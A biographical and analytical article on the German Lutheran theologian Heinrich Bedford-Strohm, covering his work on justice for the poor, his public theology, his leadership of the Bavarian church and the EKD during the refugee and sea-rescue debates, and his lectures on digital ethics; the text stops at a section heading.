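# Heinrich Bedford-Strohm: theologian, Bavarian bishop, chair of the EKD council and moderator of the World Council of Churches

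## Studies, parish work and the Bamberg professorship, 1981–2011

Heinrich Bedford-Strohm (born in Memmingen, Bavaria, in 1960) is a German Lutheran theologian and church leader. He held the chair of systematic theology (the study of Christian belief and ethics as a connected whole) at the University of Bamberg from 2004 to 2011. He was bishop of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria from 2011 to 2023 and chaired the council of the Evangelical Church in Germany from 2014 to 2021. Since September 2022 he has been moderator of the central committee of the World Council of Churches.

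Most German Protestants belong to self-governing regional churches (*Landeskirchen*), such as the Bavarian church. Together the regional churches form the Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), a federation headed by a synod and a council. The World Council of Churches (WCC), based in Geneva, is a worldwide fellowship of about 350 churches, mainly Protestant and Orthodox. Its central committee, chaired by the moderator, governs it between assemblies.

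### Between university and parish

Bedford-Strohm studied at Erlangen, Heidelberg and the Pacific School of Religion in Berkeley, California, from 1981 to 1988. His subjects were theology, law, history and political science, according to the World Council of Churches' short official biography, *Bishop Dr Heinrich Bedford-Strohm*. In 1987 he became assistant to Wolfgang Huber, who taught ethics at Heidelberg and later chaired the EKD council. Heidelberg awarded him a doctorate in February 1992.

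For the next twelve years he alternated between church and university. The University of Bamberg's *Prof. Dr. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm*, a curriculum vitae from his time as professor, lists him as a trainee minister in Heddesheim in Baden until 1994, then as the holder of a research grant for his habilitation, the second major thesis that traditionally qualifies German academics for a professorship. During the grant period he taught for a semester at Union Theological Seminary in New York. His church ordained him in 1997, and he worked as a pastor in Coburg, in northern Bavaria, while finishing the habilitation, which he completed in 1998. He was an interim professor at Giessen from 1999 to 2001, then worked in Coburg again, at the city church of St. Moriz, until February 2004. He took up the Bamberg chair that April. From January 2009 he was also extraordinary professor at Stellenbosch in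 South Africa, a country whose theologians strongly influenced his thinking about church and politics.

### Priority for the poor

In *Vorrang für die Armen* ("Priority for the Poor"), his published doctoral thesis, Bedford-Strohm (1993) traces the subject to his stay in Berkeley and to voluntary work at a centre for homeless people in Heidelberg. Between 1988 and 1990, ecumenical assemblies in Stuttgart, Basel and Seoul had called for justice and placed God on the side of the poor. But delegates from very different countries had to agree on the texts quickly. They left open the hard questions of whether justice depends on need alone or also on effort, whether a modern economy can work under strict equality and, if not, how much inequality is too much. The Protestant ethicist Martin Honecker had concluded that theories of justice fail and that the word is an empty formula. Bedford-Strohm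 wanted to show that it has a definite content, namely that a society's justice depends first on how its weakest members fare.

Bedford-Strohm, a Lutheran, began with the pastoral letter on the economy that the Catholic bishops of the United States issued in 1986. It was the first time a rich Western church had explicitly centred its idea of social justice on the "option for the poor", a concept from Latin American liberation theology. He agreed with the bishops in substance but thought the letter lacked an argument that people without Christian faith could follow. In most of the book, he tries to supply one.

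Bedford-Strohm begins with the Bible, working through a reading by two Latin American theologians, Clodovis Boff and Jorge Pixley, and checking it against other scholarship. He gives most weight to the exodus from Egypt because it links God's name with the freeing of slaves. The Old Testament scholar Norbert Lohfink had pointed out that Israel's neighbours also called their gods helpers of the poor, yet accepted harsh social conditions. In the exodus story, by contrast, poverty is something people have made and can change. Bedford-Strohm also discusses the parable the prophet Nathan tells King David, in which a rich man takes a poor man's only lamb. David condemns the rich man, and Nathan replies that David is the man. Bedford-Strohm concludes that nobody may use the option for the poor to justify those in power, since its purpose is to call them to account, and he applies this rule throughout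 the rest of the book.

He then arranges the theological grounds under creation, covenant and cross. Human beings bear God's image whatever they achieve, so nobody may treat them merely as a means, and the weak are most at risk of being treated that way. The laws of Israel's covenant gave widows, orphans, strangers and slaves a right to protection rather than leaving them dependent on charity. And if God suffered in Christ as a poor man, a community is to be judged by how it treats the poor.

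Bedford-Strohm argues that taking the side of the poor serves justice for everyone. He does not regard poverty as holy or think that poor people automatically have more insight or piety. He sees a lack of participation at the core of every form of injustice, so he rejects help that leaves people dependent and holds that those who speak for the poor should aim to make themselves unnecessary. He uses the same point against the sociologist Peter Berger, who had argued that anyone who cares about the material welfare of the poor should choose capitalism. Bedford-Strohm leaves the economic question open but replies that material provision cannot be the only test, because people may be provided for and still be excluded.

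#### The part played by John Rawls

He turns to the American philosopher John Rawls for the argument from reason. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Anyone might be among the worst off, so Rawls expected them to agree on equal basic liberties for all and fair equality of opportunity. They would accept economic inequalities only where these most benefit the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. Bedford-Strohm sees this principle as the secular and more exact counterpart of the option for the poor, since neither the bishops nor Boff and Pixley had given a criterion for how much inequality is legitimate. He calls Rawls's theory a "cornerstone" of a philosophical understanding of justice.

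Bedford-Strohm adopts Rawls's theory with two changes. Where Rawls gives "the right" priority over "the good", Bedford-Strohm prefers to say that the right sets limits to the good, which leaves more room for people's own ideas of a good life. He also makes a substantive change to the difference principle, adding that inequalities must be compatible with the "fair value" of everyone's liberty. How much use citizens can make of free speech depends on what they own relative to others, so a wide gap in wealth can weaken political liberty even when the poor gain in absolute terms. Rawls had seen this problem but treated it as a matter of application.

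The toughest opponent in the book is Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, who held that people own their talents and what they earn with them. Bedford-Strohm tests this view with the example of the footballer Franz Beckenbauer. On Nozick's premises, Beckenbauer has no obligation to the long-term unemployed, and taxing him to fund a programme for them uses him as a tool. On Rawls's premises, nobody earns the gifts he is born with or the surroundings in which they develop, so a share of the proceeds belongs to everyone, and Beckenbauer can agree to this because he might one day need such help himself. Bedford-Strohm finds Rawls's view far more plausible, but he concedes that the two philosophers start from different views of freedom and that rational argument reaches a limit there. This seriously limits his own argument, which makes the option for the poor intelligible to non-Christians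 who already regard people as free, equal and bound to one another, but which Nozick's followers can still reject.

He also has to explain how a theologian can borrow from a theory that deliberately leaves questions of ultimate truth aside. He argues that Rawls left them aside so that people with different convictions could each support the result for their own reasons, which can include theological ones. Theology must still examine the theory's premises. He judges them acceptable because even Karl Barth, who was not known for seeking agreement with philosophers, had described human beings as made for life with others.

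#### The test for policy

The book ends with ten "dimensions" of justice. Among them are the social obligations of property, the priority of need over performance, and the idea that freedom and equality depend on each other. Bedford-Strohm does not tie them to capitalism or socialism; he wants reform from within whatever system a country has. For economic policy he turns them into questions:

- Does a measure help disadvantaged groups, or does it burden them further?
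- Does the material position of the poor improve?
- Do they merely receive payments, or do they also gain a larger part in social life, for example through work?
- Does the argument for the measure respect the priority of need, or does it treat performance as a value in itself?
- Does it play individual freedom off against equality?

His one concrete demand was that the federal government produce a yearly poverty report. The number of people on social assistance in West Germany had risen by 56 percent between 1980 and 1988, from about 2.1 to 3.3 million, but there was little public debate about poverty. He proposed that the report replace growth of the national product as the accepted indicator of prosperity, and that every ministry check its decisions against it. The Paritätischer Wohlfahrtsverband, a large welfare association, and a number of social scientists had already made the same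 demand. It shows that he expected theology to settle what a government has to look at and to leave the choice of instruments to political argument.

### Communicative freedom

Bedford-Strohm's habilitation thesis, published in 1999 as *Gemeinschaft aus kommunikativer Freiheit* ("Community out of Communicative Freedom"), deals with what holds a modern society together. "Communicative freedom" means freedom that people realize in their relations with others rather than in independence from them. The idea goes back to Martin Luther's 1520 treatise on Christian liberty, which joined the freedom of a Christian to the service of others. If freedom already includes such service, community can grow out of it, and a society does not have to give up liberty to gain cohesion.

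Bedford-Strohm's doctoral thesis was the basis for his account of communicative freedom. In it he defended Rawls against the communitarians, philosophers who start from shared traditions and membership in a community, and warned against forcing an ideology of community on individuals. But he also insisted that freedom entitles people to the solidarity of others as well as to protection from interference. The concept of communicative freedom also links him closely to his teacher, Huber. The University of Bamberg's *Veröffentlichungen Prof. Dr. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm* (2022), a list of his publications, includes an essay that interprets Huber's whole work from that standpoint.

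### Public theology

By his Bamberg years, Bedford-Strohm was calling his work public theology, which brings religious reasons into public debate in terms that people of other beliefs can follow and test. In *Prophetic witness and public discourse in European societies*, a paper he first gave in Pretoria, Bedford-Strohm (2010) calls it a form of liberation theology for a civil society. Liberation theology developed under dictatorship and oppression, where it was fitting to deny the legitimacy of those in power. In a democracy, politicians depend on elections and elections depend on public opinion, so a church that wants to improve the lives of the poor has to help form that opinion. It must be "bilingual", able to use both the Bible and secular argument. He draws on South African theologians such as Nico Koopman, who had watched their churches move from resistance under apartheid to the more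 technical debates of a free country. His doctoral thesis had already combined biblical and secular argument, drawing on the exodus and Rawls.

Bedford-Strohm adopts four criteria from Hermann Barth, a theologian and church official, for deciding when a church should speak out like the biblical prophets and when it should argue patiently like everyone else. Prophetic speech is appropriate when an exceptional amount is at stake, when the matter touches people's conscience and identity, when no time is left for long discussion, and when the moment calls for truth without compromise.

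He adds his own conditions to these. The aim must be a real improvement for the most disadvantaged, and the speaker must have a relationship of respect with those he criticizes, as Nathan did with David. Bedford-Strohm calls this "connected criticism", a phrase from the American philosopher Michael Walzer. In his view, a prophet may denounce an injustice without having a remedy, but has no moral advantage over people who work for justice in small steps. He also distrusts the prophetic label, because those who claim God's authority can use it to shield themselves from objections. He regards prophetic speech as an obstacle to change when it stops the exchange of arguments.

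These rules are sensible, but a church still has to decide for itself whether time has run out, and its members may disagree about that as sharply as about the policy itself.

The other influence was Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the Lutheran theologian whom the Nazis executed in 1945 for his part in the resistance. His influence on the doctoral thesis was small, but it grew later. Bonhoeffer had distinguished between what the church really is and how far it lives up to this, and the thesis uses the same distinction to argue that people remain free and equal even when they act otherwise. Bedford-Strohm had gone to Union Theological Seminary on a Bonhoeffer exchange programme, and he returned in 2007 to give a Bonhoeffer lecture on poverty and public theology. In 2009 he published an article on Bonhoeffer as a public theologian. His 2011 essay "The View from Below" presents Bonhoeffer and his friend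 Eberhard Bethge as advocates of social justice. Bonhoeffer gave him a German Lutheran precedent for this perspective, which he had first learned from Latin American Catholics.

According to the publisher's notice for LIT Verlag's *Prophetic Witness*, Bedford-Strohm was director of the Dietrich Bonhoeffer Research Centre for Public Theology in Bamberg. He and the South African ethicist Etienne de Villiers edited the book, which grew out of the Pretoria conference and was the first in a series on theology in the public square. Bedford-Strohm also took part in the founding conference of the Global Network for Public Theology in May 2007.

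### Bioethics for the World Council of Churches

Biotechnology was the first technology he approached in this way. He belonged to the WCC's international working group on bioethics from 2001 to 2007. In February 2006 he presented the group's new discussion document to the WCC assembly in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and in December 2007 he spoke on biotechnology and public theology at a WCC consultation on genetics in Johannesburg.

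He had entered the debate in 2000 with an article against preimplantation diagnosis, the genetic testing of embryos before their transfer to the womb. An essay on stem cell research and human cloning followed in *The Ecumenical Review* in 2002. He kept returning to human dignity. He lectured on it to the bioethics group in Washington in 2003 and published an essay on biotechnology titled "Dignity or Commodity?" in 2004. In his doctoral thesis he had already used dignity, in the sense that no person may be a mere means, to judge economic arrangements.

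### The poverty memorandum of 2006

The best example of public theology in practice from these years is an EKD memorandum on poverty in Germany. Bedford-Strohm had sat on the commission for social questions since May 2000, and from June 2005 to June 2006 he chaired the group that prepared the text. An EKD memorandum (*Denkschrift*) is a long position paper on a public question. A standing commission of experts usually drafts it, and the EKD council decides whether to publish it.

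According to Bedford-Strohm, the commission included the secretary of the employers' association, a vice-president of the trade union federation, several members of parliament, a former cabinet minister, economists and theologians. A small drafting group repeatedly revised the text and brought it back to the full commission until the members could agree. Bedford-Strohm remarks that the council may still discard a text it dislikes. This procedure makes sharp language difficult, but the resulting text already has support well beyond the church.

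The council published the memorandum *Just Participation* in July 2006. Unemployment stood at around 10 percent, and unskilled workers were losing their jobs to cheaper countries and had little prospect of finding new ones. The memorandum's central idea comes straight from the 1993 book: the option for the poor means that every member of society must be able to take part in it. The council therefore asked for "enabling justice" alongside the redistribution of money, above all through heavy investment in education for people from families that had long been poor. It wanted people to take responsibility for themselves, but held that society first had to enable them to do so. The last chapter criticised the parishes, which had become communities of the educated middle class. The council wrote that a church that neither demands justice nor opens its heart to the poor "is not the Church of Jesus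 Christ".

Bedford-Strohm reports praise from all political parties and a livelier public debate about poverty. Soon afterwards the government financed a programme of 100,000 jobs for unskilled unemployed people, and he sees reason to believe the churches' voice was one of its "midwives". The evidence for this is thin, because he was judging the success of a working group he had chaired and the only link he offers is the timing. The praise is better attested, and it fits the make-up of a commission that had settled the main disputes in advance.

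Two years later, in July 2008, the same commission gave entrepreneurs a "conditional yes" in its memorandum on business ethics. It argued that making a profit can serve the community if the law spreads the gains widely and companies respect the dignity of their employees. Critics around the theologian Ulrich Duchrow saw the text as a surrender to neoliberalism, published a book against it and collected about 1,100 signatures for its withdrawal. Bedford-Strohm defended the commission's approach, arguing that people of good will can disagree about which economic policy helps the poor and that the church should not bind its option for the poor to a single political programme.

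He considered a third text, the council's July 2009 statement on the financial crisis, the most prophetic of the three, and suspected that this was partly because a small group had written it, with only two members from the commission. Chancellor Angela Merkel and the federal president came to hear Huber present it in Berlin, and Franz Segbers, who had started the signature campaign with Duchrow, praised it highly. Bedford-Strohm knew that so much approval could be dangerous. Cardinal Karl Lehmann had once complained that politicians had praised an earlier critical church paper to death. Bedford-Strohm answered that when a party has publicly applauded a church's principles, the church has the best basis for judging what the party then does.

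## Bishop of Bavaria and chair of the EKD council, 2011–2023

As a professor, Bedford-Strohm had helped draft texts that the EKD council could publish or discard. In 2011 the synod of the Bavarian church chose him to succeed Johannes Friedrich as bishop, and three years later he became chair of the council. He chaired it until 2021 and remained bishop until 2023. The posts gave him little power to issue orders, but they made him one of the best-known Protestants in Germany.

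### The two offices

In the Bavarian election he defeated Susanne Breit-Keßler, one of the church's regional bishops, according to the Cathcon blog post *Conclave takes place in Bavaria* (2023). She would have been the first woman to hold the position. He took office at the end of October 2011.

Under the constitution of the Bavarian church (ELKB), *Kirchenverfassung* (2020), the bishop has broad freedom to speak on his own authority but very little power to make decisions alone. The synod elects a bishop for twelve years. A candidate needs the votes of two thirds of all synod members in the first two ballots, and a majority of all members after that. The bishop may preach in any parish, ordain ministers and have messages read out in church services. He represents the church in public and chairs its governing board, but the board's members are equals and share responsibility for its decisions.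 The synod passes the church's laws and budget. If the bishop objects to one of its decisions, it must vote again at its next session, and he cannot object a second time. He may dissolve the synod only if he is convinced that it has violated the Lutheran confession on essential points.

The chair of the EKD council has even less authority over the churches he speaks for. Bedford-Strohm had belonged to the council for a year when its chair, Nikolaus Schneider, resigned early to care for his sick wife. On 11 November 2014, in Dresden, Bedford-Strohm won the election to succeed him on the first ballot with 106 of 125 votes, as Anglican Ink's *Bavarian bishop elected as EKD leader* (2014) reported. At the regular election in Bremen exactly a year later, he received 124 of 125 votes, according to EKD's *Bedford-Strohm re-elected* (2015), for a term that ran until 2021.

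In these elections, the EKD synod votes together with the Church Conference, to which the leadership of each regional church sends representatives. The winner needs a two-thirds majority. Under the EKD's constitution, *Grundordnung der Evangelischen Kirche in Deutschland* (2020), the 15-member council leads and administers the EKD, represents it to the outside world and may issue public statements when the synod is not in session. Its chair also presides over the Church Conference and has the deciding vote when the council is tied. But EKD laws for the regional churches on new subjects bind only those that consent. A news agency report carried by the Belgian broadcaster BRF described the chair as the church's mouthpiece, who could set a course but could not govern the 20 independent churches. DW reported in *New top German Protestant bishop named* (2014) that Bedford-Strohm wanted a closer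 union among them.

### Refugees in 2015

The other church leaders agreed with Bedford-Strohm on refugees, so he did not need to command anyone. On 10 September 2015, days after Germany had admitted thousands of people stranded in Hungary, the heads of Germany's Protestant regional churches published a joint statement, *On the current refugee situation*. They called it a Christian responsibility to welcome refugees and a humanitarian duty to save people from drowning. They asked for legal routes into Europe, which they thought would do most to reduce the dangers refugees faced, and welcomed discussion of an immigration law for people seeking work. They wanted the police to pursue smugglers. They also said that German society shared the blame for the causes of their flight through its trade, arms deliveries and way of life.

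Bedford-Strohm was blunter on 5 October, when he and Cardinal Reinhard Marx, chairman of the Catholic bishops' conference, gave an interview to Matthias Drobinski of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. He had stood at the Serbian-Hungarian border the day before Hungary closed its fence. He said that walls and barbed wire on Germany's borders would contradict central principles of the Christian faith. He thought they would also fail, since fences in Europe only brought more business to smuggling gangs. He praised Chancellor Angela Merkel for trying to combine humanity with political control, and estimated that 120,000 volunteers in the Protestant church were teaching German and helping refugees with everyday life.

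He disagreed with parts of the stricter asylum law that Merkel's government was preparing. The law would keep refugees in reception centres for up to six months, even when relatives in Germany could take them in. He also doubted the value of declaring more countries "safe", which makes it harder for their citizens to get asylum. People from Kosovo made up 42 percent of refugees in February but only 1.6 percent by July, although Kosovo was not yet on the list. He attributed the fall to information campaigns against the smugglers' false promises.

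He did not expect integration to be easy. Some newcomers, he said, brought conflicts from home and different ideas about women, family and sexuality, and Germany had to enforce its constitution. He wanted refugees to be allowed to work as soon as possible. He also returned to the central question of his doctoral thesis, how a policy affects the weakest. A Syrian doctor would soon manage alone, he argued, but a Syrian who could not read would need help for longer, and that help must not come at the expense of the long-term unemployed or single mothers, so new spending would be needed.

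He left open how many people Germany could take in and what it should do if arrivals continued at the same rate. He said that helpers and local authorities were close to exhaustion, but he urged people to approach the problem with confidence instead of fear. The question of how many to admit soon divided the governing parties. Horst Seehofer, the Bavarian premier, had congratulated him in 2014 on his "clear stances on social and ethical questions", but by January 2016 Seehofer was demanding a limit of 200,000 refugees a year.

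Bedford-Strohm's contact with the Bavarian government still continued. A speech on refugee policy, Christian ideals and practical reason, published by the Bavarian interior ministry, discussed one of his Christmas sermons. The speaker said that ideals and practical reason did not have to conflict, and that the task was to keep the gap between them as small as possible.

### The rescue ship

By 2019 the dispute had moved to the Mediterranean, where private organizations were rescuing migrants from unsafe boats. When Italy confiscated one of their ships, the Sea-Watch 3, and planned heavier penalties for rescuers, Bedford-Strohm demanded an end to the "criminalisation of sea rescues", according to EKD's *Sea Watch confiscation meets with sharp criticism*. That June, participants at the *Kirchentag*, a large biennial Protestant gathering, called on the EKD to send its own ship.

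The EKD did so through United4Rescue, an alliance it helped found at the end of the year. Thies Gundlach, a senior EKD official, chaired the association behind it, according to Sea-Watch's *The alliance United4Rescue has a rescue ship*. In January 2020 the alliance and Sea-Watch, which was to operate the ship, bought the *Poseidon*, a 60-metre former research vessel, in Kiel. Donors had raised the money within six weeks. The price was 1.3 million euros according to United4Rescue's *Humanity 1*, while the British newspaper Church Times reported a successful bid of 1.5 million. The new owners christened the ship *Sea-Watch 4* on 20 February.

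The pandemic delayed the conversion, and the ship did not leave Spain until August. By then more than 500 organizations supported the alliance. Bedford-Strohm responded to the suggestion that the project was a gesture by calling it "more than symbolism", according to Premier Christian News' *German Protestant Church to send migrant rescue ship to Mediterranean*. The crew rescued 353 people on the first voyage. In September the Italian authorities detained the ship in Palermo, and Bedford-Strohm accused those who obstructed sea rescue of accepting that people would drown, according to Church Times' *German bishop condemns Italians for preventing Sea-Watch 4 from sailing* (2020).

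By January 2020, Palermo had made him an honorary citizen for his work on sea rescue, and he had received death threats over the same issue, the Italian Protestant weekly Riforma (2020) reported. A year later he was still criticizing European governments for blocking private rescue ships while refusing to resume rescues themselves. He called the refugee camps at Lipa in Bosnia and on the Greek island of Lesbos a "moral bankruptcy" of Europe (Riforma, 2021).

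The project also divided Protestants. A set of teaching materials, Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Wir schicken ein Schiff*, lists Bedford-Strohm and Sigurd Rink, the EKD's bishop for the armed forces, among its supporters. Ulrich Körtner, professor of systematic theology in Vienna, opposed it, as did church members who wrote letters of protest. The exercises in Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Ulrich Körtner* indicate that he wanted the churches to do more for people in the Greek refugee camps. Pupils also have to look for Luther's doctrine of the two kingdoms in his argument. This doctrine separates the church's task of preaching the gospel from the state's task of keeping order by law and force, which gives a Lutheran reason for leaving border policy to governments. Kunstmann (2022), in *Schiffbruch mit Beibooten*, made the more practical objection that the Red Cross could do such work better.

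Kunstmann's objection is weaker than it looks, because an experienced rescue organization ran the ship and the church mainly supplied money and public support. Bedford-Strohm could also point out that no state rescue service was operating in the area. Körtner's objection is harder to answer, because the rescue of 353 people does not show whether the same effort would have helped more people in the camps, or whether a church should take on a task because governments refuse it.

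### Force, climate and assisted dying

In 2014 Bedford-Strohm supported military intervention in Iraq against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that was murdering and expelling Yazidis and Christians, and he visited refugee camps in the north of the country. He argued that there was a duty to protect people from mass murder when nothing else would stop it. This fitted the EKD's doctrine of "just peace", set out in its 2007 peace memorandum, which gives priority to non-violent means and allows force only as a last resort to uphold the law. The EKD synod passed a resolution on northern Iraq and Syria the day after Bedford-Strohm was elected chair.

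Russia's attack on Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder case. Ukraine had a clear right to defend itself, but Russia had nuclear weapons, and outside help could widen the war. On 12 April he gave an online lecture for the University of Bamberg on whether military force can bring about a just peace, announced in ELKB's *Landesbischof Bedford-Strohm spricht zum Thema* (2022). He faced the war again a few months later at the WCC, which had a Russian member church.

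He was already pressing for faster action on climate change when he became EKD chair, and he took part in the 2015 Paris climate summit. He based his argument on the priority for the poor, since droughts and floods do most harm to people who have contributed least to the emissions that cause them. The church leaders' statement of September 2015 listed climate change first among the reasons refugees flee.

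He took a more conservative position on assisted dying. In 2015, while the German parliament was debating a ban on organized help with suicide, he published a book against assisted dying, *Leben dürfen – Leben müssen* ("Allowed to Live, Obliged to Live"). He feared that once such help became a normal service, old and sick people would feel they had to justify staying alive. He wanted better palliative care instead, and accepted that doctors may stop treatment and let a patient die. Parliament passed the ban that November, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2020.

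In January 2021, after the court's ruling, the theologians Reiner Anselm and Isolde Karle, together with Ulrich Lilie, president of the Protestant welfare organization Diakonie, proposed in a newspaper article that church institutions might offer assisted suicide under professional supervision. Ralf Meister, the bishop of Hanover, had also defended a right to end one's own life. The EKD continued to reject organized assistance, but as chair, Bedford-Strohm had no authority to stop a fellow bishop or the head of Diakonie from publicly arguing the opposite.

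### Cardinal Marx and the Reformation anniversary

Marx was archbishop of Munich, where Bedford-Strohm also had his office. The two men already knew each other well in 2014, when Marx congratulated him on his election in a letter hoping for "good steps forward" together. Bedford-Strohm admired Pope Francis's attempts to make the Catholic Church more modest. Bedford-Strohm and Marx decided to make the 500th anniversary of the Reformation in 2017 an ecumenical event. In earlier centuries, the anniversary had been celebrated as a Protestant victory over Rome.

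In October 2016 Bedford-Strohm and Cardinal Reinhard Marx led a joint pilgrimage of Protestant and Catholic church leaders to the Holy Land. They took off their pectoral crosses to visit the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, a site sacred to Jews and Muslims and under Muslim administration, and did not wear them at the Western Wall either. They said they did this out of respect for their hosts in a tense situation. Critics in Germany, including the historian Michael Wolffsohn, accused them of hiding the central symbol of their faith. The explanation is reasonable for guests at a disputed holy place, but Bedford-Strohm had asked Christians to state their convictions openly in public life, and many people in Germany who saw the photographs thought he had done the opposite.

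Plans for the anniversary continued despite the dispute. On 11 March 2017 he and Marx held a service of repentance and reconciliation in Hildesheim, at which each church asked forgiveness for what it had done to the other. The Bavarian state government also took part, with an exhibition in Coburg that the Bayerisches Kultusministerium announced in *Kultusminister Ludwig Spaenle gratuliert Landesbischof Bedford-Strohm zur Wiederwahl als Ratsvorsitzender*. He and Marx shared the 2020 Augsburg Peace Prize for their work together. Despite their friendship, the main obstacle between the churches remained, since Catholic rules still barred Protestants from communion in all but exceptional cases.

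### The charge of politicization

Complaints about the ship were part of a wider criticism that the church had become too political. In 2016 Wolfgang Schäuble, a Protestant who was then finance minister, wrote that the church sometimes gave the impression of caring more about politics than about faith. This criticism continued after Bedford-Strohm's terms ended. The magazine The European Conservative cites his description of 2015 as one of the best years in Germany's history and the photographs of him aboard a rescue ship in Sicily. Kunstmann instead complained that church leaders considered merely appearing in the media a success while the church declined.

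Bedford-Strohm replied that anyone who is pious must also be political. He argued that the Bible joins love of God to love of neighbour, and that a Christian who cares about hungry or persecuted people cannot ignore the political decisions that affect them. In 2014 he had also pointed out that politicians themselves were looking for guidance on many questions.

This is a reply to people who want religion to be a private matter, but not a full reply to Schäuble or Körtner, who accepted that faith has political consequences but objected to how church leaders drew them. Bedford-Strohm had allowed for such disagreement when he defended the EKD's business memorandum in 2008, but in 2015 he declared border fences incompatible with central Christian principles. His own criteria for prophetic speech might justify the difference, since lives were at stake and time was short. Even so, a Protestant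 who favoured tighter borders could reasonably feel that the bishop had left no room for debate.

### Membership and abuse

Seehofer hoped in 2014 that Bedford-Strohm's modern, communicative style would attract young people to the church, but membership kept falling. The EKD's churches had 23.4 million members when Bedford-Strohm became chair and, according to CNE.news' *Annette Kurschus chosen to lead German church*, 20.2 million when he left seven years later, a loss of about 14 percent.

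These numbers do not prove that politics drove people away, though his critics could cite them. The Catholic Church was shrinking too, and both churches lost members through deaths as well as resignations. The decline also continued after he left office, and taz reported that the two churches together lost about 1.2 million members in 2025. The figures are equally weak evidence that a church with a clear public voice would keep its members.

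Sexual abuse did more direct damage to the church's credibility. The EKD synod had passed a resolution on investigating abuse cases on 12 November 2014, the day after his election, but progress was slow. In 2020 the EKD commissioned an independent study of abuse in the Protestant churches and Diakonie and set up an advisory board of survivors. It suspended the board in May 2021 after conflicts among its members and with the church. When the synod met that November to choose his successor, survivors were still asking it to make the issue the responsibility of the church's leaders. Annette Kurschus, who won the election with 126 votes, promised to do so. She resigned two years later over her handling of a suspected abuse case.

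In APuZ (2023), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, the social scientist Sabine Andresen found that victims often still had to fight for recognition of their suffering. The study commissioned in 2020 appeared in January 2024, after Bedford-Strohm had left both offices. The researchers identified at least 2,225 victims and 1,259 alleged perpetrators since 1946. They considered these numbers only a fraction of the total because they had worked mainly from disciplinary files and only one of the 20 regional churches had supplied all its personnel files.

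The EKD's federal structure explains part of this, because the files belonged to the regional churches and an EKD chair could not order anyone to hand them over. It explains less about Bavaria, where Bedford-Strohm chaired the board responsible for the church's administration throughout these years. A chair could achieve much on refugees by persuading people and speaking in public, but investigating abuse required common rules and access to records, which the EKD's leaders had to negotiate church by church.

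### The end of both terms

He had announced in November 2020 that he would not stand again as EKD chair, and he handed over to Kurschus a year later. In Bavaria he served the full twelve years. When the synod met to elect his successor in March 2023, none of the four candidates won enough votes at the first attempt. At the second, it chose Christian Kopp, a regional bishop from Munich (ELKB, *Frühjahrstagung der Landessynode mit Bischofswahl und anderen wichtigen Entscheidungen beendet*, 2023).

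The Bavarian church said farewell to Bedford-Strohm on 29 October 2023 in St. Lorenz in Nuremberg, two days before his term ended. In a letter for the occasion, reported by the World Council of Churches (2023), its general secretary Jerry Pillay praised his public theology and his work for refugees and climate justice. By then, more than 20,000 people were listening to his daily meditations online. He continued to preach about sea rescue after leaving office, and epd-Dokumentation's collection *Predigtreihe zivile Seenotrettung* (2026) includes his sermon on a passage in Isaiah about sheltering fugitives.

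## Digitalization and artificial intelligence in his lectures and writing

Bedford-Strohm did his most detailed work on digital technology in 2020 and 2021, near the end of his time as chair of the EKD council. He had already judged biotechnology by the standard of human dignity, and he now applied that standard, together with the priority for the poor, to data companies, algorithms and robots.

### The argument of the 2020 article

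In *The Ethical Challenges of the Digital Age*, an article in the WCC's journal *The Ecumenical Review*, Bedford-Strohm (2020) looks for a position "between promises of salvation and prophecies of doom". He begins with six areas of concern: the exposure of private life through access to personal data, the effect of algorithms on how people communicate, the concentration of power in a few corporations, changes to work, military uses of digital technology, and the merging of human beings and machines.

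His second step is to argue theologically that the Bible defines human beings first by their relation to God and their difference from God, rather than through themselves. He concludes that public discourse needs rescuing, that the digital transformation must become accountable to society, and that theology should offer a view of humanity that includes both its vulnerability and its "deep freedom".

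The second step supports the last of these conclusions most strongly. If people's worth comes from their relation to God, they do not lose it when a machine outperforms them, and no collection of data can measure it. If they differ from God, they are finite, and weakness is part of being human rather than a fault for engineers to remove. The other two conclusions need a further premise, that free people must listen to one another and account for how they use their power. Bedford-Strohm's older idea of communicative freedom can supply that premise.

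A reader without his faith could accept the first two conclusions on democratic grounds alone, and could also agree that people are fragile and depend on each other. His reason for the third is harder to share. In his doctoral thesis he had looked for a secular counterpart to the biblical argument and found one in Rawls. He returned to the subject in a Berlin lecture in September 2021, where he said it was not enough to speak of a general humanity with general relationships. Christians, he said, understand human beings through Jesus, whom he described as vulnerable, tortured and powerless, and so they see relationships "from below". This explains why a Christian should look first at those whom technology harms, but it gives a non-Christian no reason to reject the hope of escaping human weakness by merging with machines.

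### Printing, boycotts and the church's own data

In *Update der Reformation*, a lecture given in Landau on 17 September 2021, Bedford-Strohm (2021) compared digitalization with the spread of printing in the sixteenth century. Without printing, he said, there would have been no Reformation, because few people could have afforded a handwritten copy of Luther's Bible. But printers also produced leaflets that vilified religious opponents and stirred up hatred, with terrible consequences in the Thirty Years' War. Printing spread Luther's own hate speech against Jews as well.

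Comparing the internet with early printing makes it harder to see online hatred as wholly new, or to consider a medium good because the church has benefited from it. The comparison is limited, though, because early printing had many owners, while Bedford-Strohm's main complaint about the internet is that a few companies control it.

He nevertheless opposed a church boycott of Facebook or Instagram. He said a boycott would send a clear signal against monopolies but change little, and the church would lose its chance to influence them. He preferred constant criticism from inside and, wherever possible, building alternatives that met ethical standards.

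Much of the lecture dealt with what the church could do online. A project called "Digital Steeples" had made 18,527 church sites easier to find in search engines, map services and voice assistants. In the 30 days before 3 September 2021, it led to 70,100 requests for directions and 22,100 telephone calls. More than 700 people had registered for a church hackathon, a short event for developing projects together, which produced 50 projects. Video meetings let him talk to fellow bishops in Tanzania, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda without the emissions of a flight.

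He was less satisfied with how the church kept in touch with its members. The EKD did not have their email addresses, and when it asked the regional churches for membership data, they refused, citing data protection. Baby-food companies sent parcels to the parents of newborns, but the church did not buy such data and sent no invitation to a baptism. Bedford-Strohm wanted the church to use data much more boldly, because it had nothing to sell and only wanted to tell people that God loved them.

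This is in some tension with the 2020 article, in which his first concern is the exposure of private life. A family may not want the church to know about a birth, even if the church's purpose is good, and he did not explain how parents would consent. The regional churches' refusal was therefore more than bureaucratic caution.

### Unequal access

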